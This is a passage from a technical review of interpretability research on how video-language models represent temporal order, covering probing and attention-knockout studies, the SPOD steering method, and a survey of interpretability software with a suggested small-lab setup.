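The video encoders' high scores are more informative, but static features tied to a time step, such as "broken glass at step 1", could also produce them.

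Complete systems did much worse. GPT-4o scored 52.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.9 percent, though newer models have since replaced both. Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVideo2VL, which connects InternVideo2 to a language model, scored between 49.3 and 50.0 percent, even after Han and colleagues fine-tuned their projectors and language models on the task.

### What the projector keeps

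InternVideo2VL uses a Q-Former, a projector in which a fixed number of learned queries gather information from all the video tokens. The Q-Former's output tokens therefore no longer correspond to particular time steps. Han and colleagues compared it with two simpler projectors that average neighboring tokens and then apply a small network. One averages only within a time step, so it keeps all 16 steps. The other keeps more spatial detail but merges groups of four steps.

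For each combination, they trained the projector from scratch, adapted the language model and left the encoder frozen. The table gives accuracy on the forward-or-backward task, before and after InternVideo2's training on text.

| Projector | Video tokens | Before language alignment (%) | After language alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 256 or 1,024 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Merges time steps | 256 | 78.8 | 63.9 |
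| Preserves time steps | 256 | 92.0 | 68.2 |
| Merges time steps | 1,024 | 91.8 | 70.3 |
| Preserves time steps | 1,024 | 95.1 | 73.1 |

For the encoder that had not yet been trained on text, preserving the time steps adds 13 points with 256 tokens but only three with 1,024, so preserving them matters more when the projector compresses more heavily.

The Q-Former's failure is harder to interpret. A Q-Former has to learn which visual features to attend to, so it may need more training than the other two projectors, and one pass over about 169,000 clips may not have been enough. InternVideo2VL's own Q-Former had much more training and also failed, but its input came from the language-aligned encoder. Training a Q-Former longer on the unaligned encoder would show whether the failure comes from too little training or from the Q-Former's design.

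A time-preserving projector is not enough either. Han and colleagues combined one with the unaligned encoder and trained the system on about a million general visual-instruction examples. It scored 50.7 percent with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. Adding forward-or-backward questions to the training data raised this to 98.1 percent, above the human score. The order was therefore already available in a usable form, but general training had not taught the language model to use it for this question.

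The skill transferred only slightly. The same addition raised the average on TVBench, a benchmark of temporal questions, from 41.6 to 42.8 percent.

### What language alignment changes

Language alignment trains an encoder to give a video and its caption similar vectors. On InternVideo2, this training lowered the probe's accuracy from 81.1 percent to 49.5 percent, which is about chance. The encoder may lose information about playback direction because matching videos to captions rarely requires distinguishing a clip from its reverse.

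In the aligned encoder, probe accuracy rises from around the fifth layer, as in the unaligned version, then drops sharply after the 25th and reaches chance at the end. A larger aligned encoder, with six billion parameters instead of one, peaks higher but also ends near chance. Taking activations from an earlier layer may therefore recover some of the information that probes cannot detect in the final layer.

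With the aligned encoder and a time-preserving projector, the language model reached 68.2 to 73.1 percent, so the final score of 49.5 percent does not mean that alignment erased the order. The language model either decoded information that the probe could not, or worked out the direction by comparing time steps, which the probe was unable to do. In either case, alignment may still have made the order harder to read, and the lower scores in every row except the Q-Former's suggest that it did.

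The probe can also succeed on layers where the language model fails. In the unaligned encoder, the probe was almost as accurate as people by layer 15, but the language model stayed near chance on early layers and improved sharply only at layer 25. The attentive probe can pick out a few important tokens, while the projector averages them with their neighbors before the language model receives them. This could explain part of the difference.

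### Blocking attention between frames

Other studies use attention knockout inside the language model. They block attention between chosen tokens and measure how the answer changes. Joseph and colleagues used the same kind of blocking on nearby tokens in V-JEPA 2.

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) applied this mainly to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image-language model that they fine-tuned on video. The model receives eight frames of 144 tokens each. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers because narrower windows let information get around the block. They analyzed only the TVBench questions that the model answered correctly.

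Blocking attention between frames in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. The original image model was mostly unaffected, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught the language model to compare frames. Blocking all attention between frames in layers 1 to 16 had these effects:

| Task | Options | Accuracy lost (points) | Loss expected from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
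| Opposite actions | 2 | 24.1 | 50 |
| Order of two actions | 2 | 20.2 | 50 |
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0 | 50 |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8 | 75 |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 75 |

The last column follows from the selection of questions, since accuracy starts at 100 percent. On the three tasks with two options, accuracy fell by less than half as much as it would have if the model had guessed. The model may have compared frames in later layers or read the order from the question tokens' attention to each frame. Some of the original answers may also have been lucky guesses or based on static clues.

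Information then moves from the video tokens to the question in the early and middle layers, and from the question to the last token in the middle and late ones. The probability of the correct option rises steeply from about layer 20 of 32. Kim and colleagues kept only the connections that seemed to matter: between frames in layers 6 to 15, from video to question in layers 6 to 20, and from question to last token in layers 16 to 25. This left 42 percent of all connections and lowered accuracy on TVBench from 51.5 to 51.2 percent. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 40.1 percent.

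They found that most of the information reaching the last token comes from the tokens of the correct option. This is partly a side effect of multiple choice, because blocking those tokens also hides the option. When the question had no listed options, the last token got information from the video more directly. The prompt format could therefore explain why *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports lower accuracy after blocking direct connections to the answer token. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) found that blocking attention from language to video usually hurts performance more than blocking attention between or within frames. But this block leaves the question tokens with no access to the video, so the result is weak evidence about where the model computes temporal order.

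To see what the video tokens contain, Kim and colleagues converted them into words with the language model's output layer. Words for objects and places appeared in early layers, and words for actions appeared from the middle layers on. But one of the action words, "sit", appeared around a seated person, and a single frame can show that someone is sitting.

When the model answered questions about opposite actions incorrectly, information still flowed from video to question to answer in the later stages much as it did for correct answers. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors arise in the first stage, where the language model compares frames. Blocking attention between frames made the wrong answer less likely in some cases and more likely in others. The comparison seems to have misled the model in the first group of cases and helped it in the second, though not enough to overcome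 static clues.

### Position codes, frame order and causal attention

The language model could get information about frame order from the position code added to each token's queries and keys, and from causal attention, which lets a token attend only to earlier tokens. If a kitchen frame comes before a street frame, information can flow from the kitchen tokens to the street tokens but not back. If the clip is reversed, information can flow only from the street tokens to the kitchen tokens.

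*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of position codes and frame order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions from the temporal benchmark TempCompass. Reversing the video's position codes while leaving the frames in order lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Reversing the frames while leaving the codes in place lowered it by up to 15.5 points. Position codes still matter for text. Shuffling the question's codes in the first layer lowered performance on multiple-choice questions by 53.1 points, while shuffling the video's codes did not lower it.

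This suggests that the model gets frame order mainly from causal attention. Reversing the frames also has a surprisingly small effect, given that it changes the correct answer to any question about direction or event order. Either many of the questions don't depend on frame order, or the model often ignores it.

Shi and colleagues then blocked attention in windows of five layers. Blocking it between frames did the most damage near layer 10 of 28, and blocking it from question to video did the most near layer 15. Both depths roughly match those in LLaVA-NeXT. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Kim and colleagues report relative changes in probability and Shi and colleagues report absolute ones.

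The encoder merges the eight sampled frames into four time steps. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 8 points when the question could attend only to the first step, but typically by less than 2 points when it could attend only to the last. Shi and colleagues conclude that the last step collects temporal information from the others, as causal attention would allow.

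Their efficiency test shows that the collection is incomplete. Letting the question tokens attend only to the last step in layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about causes and event order, from 75.1 to 71.9 percent. Removing all the video tokens in layers 20 to 28 left accuracy at 75.1 percent, so by layer 20 the question tokens seem to hold whatever video information the model will use.

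### Can suppressed order be recovered?

If order reaches the late layers and the model ignores it, amplifying it should help. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, claim to do this without any training. SPOD works in four steps:

1. It averages each frame's tokens in layers 8 to 16 and gives more weight to frames that resemble some frames strongly and others weakly. The question's attention to each frame also affects the weights.
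2. At layer 22, it subtracts each frame's average from the next one's and finds the four directions that account for most of these weighted differences. They form the "temporal" subspace.
3. It removes those directions from the text tokens and finds the four main directions in what remains. They form the "prior" subspace.
4. It splits the final activation h into its temporal, prior and remaining parts, and replaces it with ĥ = 1.2 h_T + 0.5 h_P + h_R.

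Scores on the scene-ordering part of VidHalluc, a benchmark for temporal errors, rose from 59.2 to 68.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 58.2 to 70.7 for VideoLLaMA2 and from 46.8 to 66.5 for Video-LLaVA. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL started much higher, at 84.0, and gained only 1.7 points.

SPOD adds no visual input, so the improvement must come from information already inside the model, but it is less clear that this information is about order. Lin and colleagues support their claim by showing that, in the middle layers, frames near scene changes have scores about 2.8 times as high as those of other frames. This shows that the model distinguishes frames that look different, as an image encoder would too, but it doesn't show that the model represents which frames came first.

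The temporal subspace also doesn't encode the direction of time. If the kitchen frame is (1, 0) and the street frame is (0, 1), the change from kitchen to street is (−1, 1), and the reverse change is (1, −1). Both lie on the same line, so with equal frame weights they define the same subspace. SPOD can't distinguish the two orders by itself, but it can amplify order information if the final activation already contains it along that line.

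Reducing the prior part may be as important as amplifying the temporal part. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, amplifying the temporal part alone added 2.5 points and halving the prior part alone added 0.6, while doing both added 9.1. The prior directions come from text tokens, so the edit may mainly weaken guesses based on the wording of the question. Running SPOD on reversed clips would test this. The system should give the reversed answer more often if SPOD recovers order, but not if it only corrects the system's guesses in general.

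### Why the accounts disagree

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) also places one failure late in the language model. Linear probes read playback direction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder with 73.1 percent accuracy, but from the last layer of its language model with only 53.0 percent. *From Vision to Language* (2026) finds a similar pattern in two models, whose preference for the correct caption on temporal items drops in later layers.

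Differences between the probes probably explain why the 73.1 percent is higher than the 50.7 percent that Han and colleagues report for the same model's encoder. Han and colleagues' probe ignores the order of the tokens, while a probe that receives the frames in order can compare them itself. Sethuraman and colleagues caution that their encoder and language-model probes also received different inputs, so the drop from 73.1 to 53.0 percent does not measure how much information about order the system lost.

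They could read camera motion with only near-chance accuracy at every stage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they argue that no change to late layers could recover it. Musa and colleagues could read camera motion easily from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, so the result reflects Qwen's encoder more than video encoders in general.

In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the answer depends on the model. They trained small adapters in three language models and left the encoders and projectors frozen. The 4,000 training clips include pairs with the same frames in opposite order, such as an object speeding up and the same object slowing down. Average accuracy on four motion benchmarks rose by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 4.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.1 for Molmo2-8B. Training on shuffled frames changed average accuracy by less than one point.

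In two of the models, a probe could already read changes of speed from the video tokens before training, with 84 and 80 percent accuracy, but the models did not use this information. Training made it available where the model produces its answer. In Molmo2-8B, which encodes frames separately, the probe reached at most 66 percent, and the language model had to learn to compute this information.

| Study | Main models | Task | Where order goes wrong |
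|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | InternVideo2 with Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B | Forward or backward | Encoder, language alignment or projector |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned on video | Opposite actions | Early comparison of frames in the language model |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Playback direction | Late layers of the language model |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two others | Order of scenes | Late layers of the language model |
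| Luan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-8B | Changes of speed | Differs between models |

The tasks also require different information from the encoder. A language model can put two scenes in order by recognizing each one and comparing their positions in the sequence, so separately encoded frames are enough. Judging whether an object speeds up requires comparing how far it moves between frames, across at least three frames. An encoder that fails Han and colleagues' probe could therefore still support correct answers about the towel and the door.

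Luan and colleagues' results also suggest that the encoder was not the only reason Han and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen models failed. Those language models received the frames in order and in principle could have learned to compare them. The newer Qwen models did learn to compare frames for speed, from far fewer clips, although with a higher learning rate and on simpler, rendered motion.

A good first test for a particular system is to train adapters in its language model on ordered and shuffled versions of the same clips. If only the ordered version helps, the encoder and projector were already passing on enough information. If neither helps, the next step is to replace the projector with one that preserves time steps, then to try an earlier encoder layer or a different encoder, repeating the training each time.

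## Choosing software, and why little of it handles video

No single program handles every step of a video interpretability study, so researchers combine several and write the missing parts themselves. The software has to load a model, name and record its activations, and let the researcher change them during a run. Most studies also need a way to train dictionaries and look through the results. Language-model researchers have good tools for all of this. Video software must also track the place and time each token came from, and show features as moving clips, because researchers can't tell from a still image whether a feature responds to movement.

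Place and time are easy to get wrong because the same token number means different things in different models. Suppose a feature is most active at token 1,000, counting everything from zero and leaving out classification tokens:

| Model | Calculation | Input frames | Patch row and column |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE-B | 5 × 196 + 1 × 14 + 6 | 10 and 11 | 1 and 6 |
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | 3 × 256 + 14 × 16 + 8 | 6 and 7 | 14 and 8 |
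| DINOv2 (base) | 3 × 256 + 14 × 16 + 8 | 3 | 14 and 8 |

The token is near the top of the picture in VideoMAE-B and near the bottom in the other two. If the video loader kept every fourth frame of the original footage, VideoMAE-B's frames 10 and 11 are frames 40 and 44 of that footage. The software therefore also has to save the original frame numbers so that researchers can find the right moment in the clip later.

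### Prisma

Prisma, the toolkit by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, comes closest to a general tool for this work. It gives access to more than 75 image and video models, records activations, and trains SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. *IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation selectivity in image transformers, lists Prisma with TransformerLens and nnsight as standard infrastructure.

It is built around HookedViT, a version of the vision transformer with named points where a researcher can read or change activations. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post about the project, explains that the developers adapted the design from TransformerLens so that researchers could avoid PyTorch's own hooks.

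Prisma supports many models, but the only video encoders among them are ViViT and the original V-JEPA. V-JEPA 2 came out after the Prisma paper, and support for V-JEPA does not automatically extend to it because the two models encode position differently. Researchers using V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE should expect to write a loader unless the repository's current model list includes their model.

The released dictionaries cover only CLIP and DINO, although the paper's conclusion mentions SAEs for video transformers. Prisma Multimodal, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 372 models in November 2025, but that total includes small ImageNet classifiers and SAEs from hyperparameter sweeps, so the number of useful dictionaries is smaller. The first ten models listed were all for CLIP or ImageNet. Researchers studying a video encoder will probably need to train a dictionary from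 scratch.

The packaged version of Prisma has also lagged behind the research. In April 2025, when the paper appeared, Safety CLI's *Vit-prisma* page listed version 0.1.4, from March 2024, as the latest release. Installing Prisma from its repository and recording the exact commit is safer than using the package.

### nnsight and plain PyTorch hooks

nnsight works with any PyTorch model, including VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer. The researcher opens a tracing block and writes ordinary Python that reads or replaces internal values, in the order in which the model computes them. Copying one token from a leftward clip into a rightward one takes a few lines. nnsight also has a wrapper for diffusers, a library of image and video generators, which makes it useful for models such as Wan.

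NDIF's *nnsight*, which began at Northeastern University, had reached version 0.6.2 by April 2026. It can run the same code remotely on models too large for a local machine, though video encoders seldom need this. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, for example, has about a billion parameters, which take up roughly 2 GB in 16-bit precision.

nnsight works with any architecture because it uses the model's own module names and tensor shapes. The researcher has to work out what those shapes mean. In TimeSformer, for example, the temporal attention step receives a single 8-frame clip as 196 separate sequences of 8 tokens, while the spatial step receives it as 8 sequences of 197. Someone who assumes that the first dimension always counts clips will average or patch the wrong things, usually without an error message.

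PyTorch hooks need no extra library. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the network finishes running, and it can save the output or return a replacement. This is enough for recording the residual stream and for most patching experiments. The usual mistake is forgetting to remove a hook, which then keeps changing later runs.

Neither approach can read a value that the model never stores. To save memory, many current models compute attention in a fused operation that doesn't store the attention weights. A researcher who wants to read them has to switch to a slower implementation or recompute them.

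### Training dictionaries and reusing other people's code

An SAE trainer needs only vectors, so researchers can use tools made for images or text to train on video activations. *Decoding Bias in Vision-Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, used the general library dictionary_learning to train TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on ImageNet. The same library should work for VideoMAE as long as each token is a separate training example. Dokme and Vishwanath's contrastive losses require custom code because they need batches of whole clips.

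Imageomics' *saev* trains SAEs on image transformers and includes a web app for browsing the resulting features. By July 2026, its repository also offered trained checkpoints. A video researcher could adapt the app, but would have to replace its still images with clips and add time to its two-dimensional grid.

Code released with a paper is usually the best way to repeat that paper's experiment. It can also clarify details the text leaves open, such as the matrix shapes VTCD uses. Applying it to another encoder is harder because the layer names and token grid are often hard-coded.

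Small projects often assemble their own tools instead. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli tried steering, patching and SAE edits on a model related to V-JEPA. The experiments changed only the encoder and targeted static features, such as the position of an arm, leaving the predictor and anything to do with motion for later. One person can therefore try basic interventions in a weekend.

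### Tools for language models

Language models have far better software support. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens (2026), released in April, supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Its developers have since verified some image and audio transformers. Lin (2026) announced an engine in *Introducing: interp-engine* that offers the same 34 named access points in every language model it supports. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library for one large model.

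Validation is the part of Lin's work most relevant to video. The team compared the outputs of more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and found errors in several of the other engines' results. If widely used language tools contain such errors, a video script with one user is at least as likely to contain them.

### WorldModelLens

WorldModelLens is the most direct attempt in 2026 to fill the gap. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built it for world models, which predict how an environment will change. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, they argue that researchers keep rewriting the same analyses because existing tools assume a language model and have no place for actions, time steps or imagined futures.

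To add a model to WorldModelLens, a researcher writes an adapter with four required functions. These encode an observation, advance the state, supply an initial state and draw a sample. The adapter also declares optional parts, such as a decoder. Probing, patching and SAE training then use the adapter instead of the model's own code. WorldModelLens stores each activation under a name and a time step, and can move long recordings from the GPU to disk.

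This design treats time more explicitly than the other tools do, but it fits recurrent models better than video encoders. A recurrent model processes one step after another, so an edit at step 5 can affect only later steps. V-JEPA 2 processes the whole clip at once, so an edit with the same label is a different experiment, because it can also change what the model represents at step 2. The built-in surprise measure has a similar limitation, because it compares two probability distributions, while V-JEPA predicts a single vector for each patch.

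WorldModelLens scores a patch by the share of the difference between two runs that it restores, then limits the score to between 0 and 1. A patch that pushes the output strongly in the wrong direction therefore scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing, so researchers should keep the scores from before this limit is applied.

Challagundla and colleagues describe the software as alpha. It has adapters for nine models, but some of the adapters reimplement an architecture without loading the published weights. The work on V-JEPA and the video generator Cosmos is unfinished. The only findings they report come from I-JEPA, which processes still images. In three of the four layers of its predictor, the patches that received the most attention were no more likely than others to matter for the prediction.

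Recording everything is slow too. A step of I-JEPA took 202.5 milliseconds alone, 227.4 with inactive hooks and 1,360.4 with full recording. At that rate, recording 10,000 steps would take 3.8 hours instead of 34 minutes. The team had not yet finalized these measurements.

The table compares the options. A version number gives the latest release known at the date shown, so newer ones may exist.

| Tool | Video encoders covered | Handling of time | Released dictionaries | Viewing features | Version |
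|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | ViViT, V-JEPA | User restores the token grid | CLIP, DINO | Images | 0.1.4 (April 2025) |
| nnsight | Any in PyTorch | User restores the token grid | None | User's own code | 0.6.2 (April 2026) |
| saev | None built in | Still images | Image models | Web app for images | 0.1.0 (undated) |
| TransformerLens | None built in | Text positions | Separate projects | Separate projects | 3.0 (April 2026) |
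| interp-engine | None built in | Text positions | Through Neuronpedia | Through Neuronpedia, for text | 1 (August 2026) |
| WorldModelLens | V-JEPA in progress | Activations stored by time step | None announced | User's own code | Alpha (June 2026) |
| PyTorch hooks | Any in PyTorch | User restores the token grid | None | User's own code | Part of PyTorch |
| Code from a single paper | Those in the paper | Specific to the experiment | Varies | Varies | Varies |

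nnsight can read and change activations in video models, so a general-purpose tool exists for those tasks. But almost no general-purpose toolkit supports current video encoders, handles their token grids, and comes with trained dictionaries and a way to watch the dictionaries' features. None of the tools released in 2026 does all of this.

### Why so few tools handle video

The most obvious obstacle is that models differ. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) lists patches 14 pixels wide for DINOv2 and 16 for V-JEPA. According to JEPA Wiki's *Vision Transformers in JEPA*, patch size, position encoding and how inputs become tokens vary even within the JEPA family. Divided attention adds another layout.

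However, language models also differ in architecture, and general tools exist for them. Earlier versions of TransformerLens required developers to fit every architecture into a single implementation. According to its migration guide, this made each new architecture laborious to add, so version 3 wraps existing models instead. Developers of video tools could do the same, so the variety of layouts makes a general tool harder to build but not impossible.

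Video encoders also have no vocabulary, so researchers can't convert their activations into words as they can with a language model. WorldModelLens offers a partial substitute by mapping activations onto CLIP's features, which researchers can compare with text. But CLIP learned from still images and captions, so the mapping may identify a cup in a clip but miss that it is tipping. The lack of a vocabulary helps explain why vision tools are behind language tools, but not why video tools are behind image tools, because image encoders have no vocabulary either.

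The amount of data better explains why less software supports video than images, since recording every layer for a large set of clips can take terabytes. It is less of an obstacle to sharing results. If a feature browser shows the 16 strongest clips for each of 6,144 dictionary entries, with an activation map for all 1,568 tokens at two bytes per value, the maps take 6,144 × 16 × 1,568 × 2 bytes, or about 308 MB. Many laboratories already have the dataset the clips come from, though its license may prevent them from showing the footage publicly.

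The scarcity of video tools is part of the reason there are no shared dictionaries and browsers, and their absence adds to the scarcity. VideoMAE has no standard dictionary, so developers have little reason to build a public browser for its features. Without a browser, each team studies its own dictionary and can't easily check another team's labels. Language researchers got past this stage with released dictionary collections such as Gemma Scope and websites such as Neuronpedia.

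Most of these obstacles would shrink if more people worked on them. Chereddy writes that researchers have rarely applied circuit methods to video, mainly because it is hard to handle space and time together. A summary of the V-JEPA 2 study by Joseph and colleagues describes it as one of the first interpretability analyses of how video encoders represent physical variables. Three of the study's contributors also led other major projects in the field: Joseph led Prisma, Garrido led the surprise tests on V-JEPA, and Kowal led VTCD.

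Funding is also scarce. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, the WorldModelLens team, who describe themselves as international students, asked for money for computing and said they had used up their savings. saev, a comparatively mature vision tool, had 64 stars on GitHub in July 2026. A shortage of people is the most plausible main cause, because language-model developers have overcome comparable differences in architecture with a larger community. But neither the funding request nor the star count proves this, and nobody seems to have measured how much each obstacle matters.

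AI coding assistants may already be changing this. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, write that building an interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a good prompt, and that finding what others have built is harder. They started a public catalog for that reason. Coding assistants should help most with loaders and browsers. They help less with validation, because someone has to know what the correct output is.

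### A set-up for a small laboratory

A small laboratory can do useful work with one GPU, a fast 1 TB drive and three pretrained encoders. VideoMAE-B takes little compute to run, V-JEPA 2 (large) was trained in a different way, and DINOv2 is the control. Storing the activations from three layers of each model for 10,000 clips of 16 frames takes about 387 GB.

Hugging Face's Transformers library includes all three. For newer encoders, researchers may have to rely on conversions by other users. *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-L/16 384*, by apiantonio, is one such conversion. It copies Meta's weights unchanged and documents a numerical comparison with the original code. Loading it runs Python code from the repository, so it is sensible to read that code and pin the version.

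nnsight or plain hooks can then record the activations. Saving them as arrays with separate axes for clip, time, row and column avoids most mistakes with token numbers. Each file also needs the source frame numbers, the model version and any scaling applied to the activations. Another laboratory cannot use a dictionary properly without that scaling.

Three quick checks catch many errors before a patching experiment:

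- Running the model with inactive hooks should give the same output as running it without them.
- Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing.
- Replacing every token at one layer with those from a second clip should give the second clip's output, since the later layers receive nothing else. If it doesn't, the hook is in the wrong place or misses some tokens.

For training dictionaries, dictionary_learning or saev's training code is a reasonable start. The feature browser can be a simple web page that loops each clip, highlights the active patches and plots the feature's value over time. It should include clips with moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, because the strongest clips alone often make a feature look more specific than it is. An option to play the clips in reverse, with activations recomputed, is also useful.

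Several parts of this set-up still need custom code. None of the tools matches two clips by event, follows an object's tokens through natural footage, or generates the balanced clips for the No-False-Positives test. Tests of V-JEPA 2's predictor also need custom masks and a record of which tokens are missing. Video encoders have no shared set of reference results, so a laboratory can confirm that its recordings match the model but has little to compare its features with.
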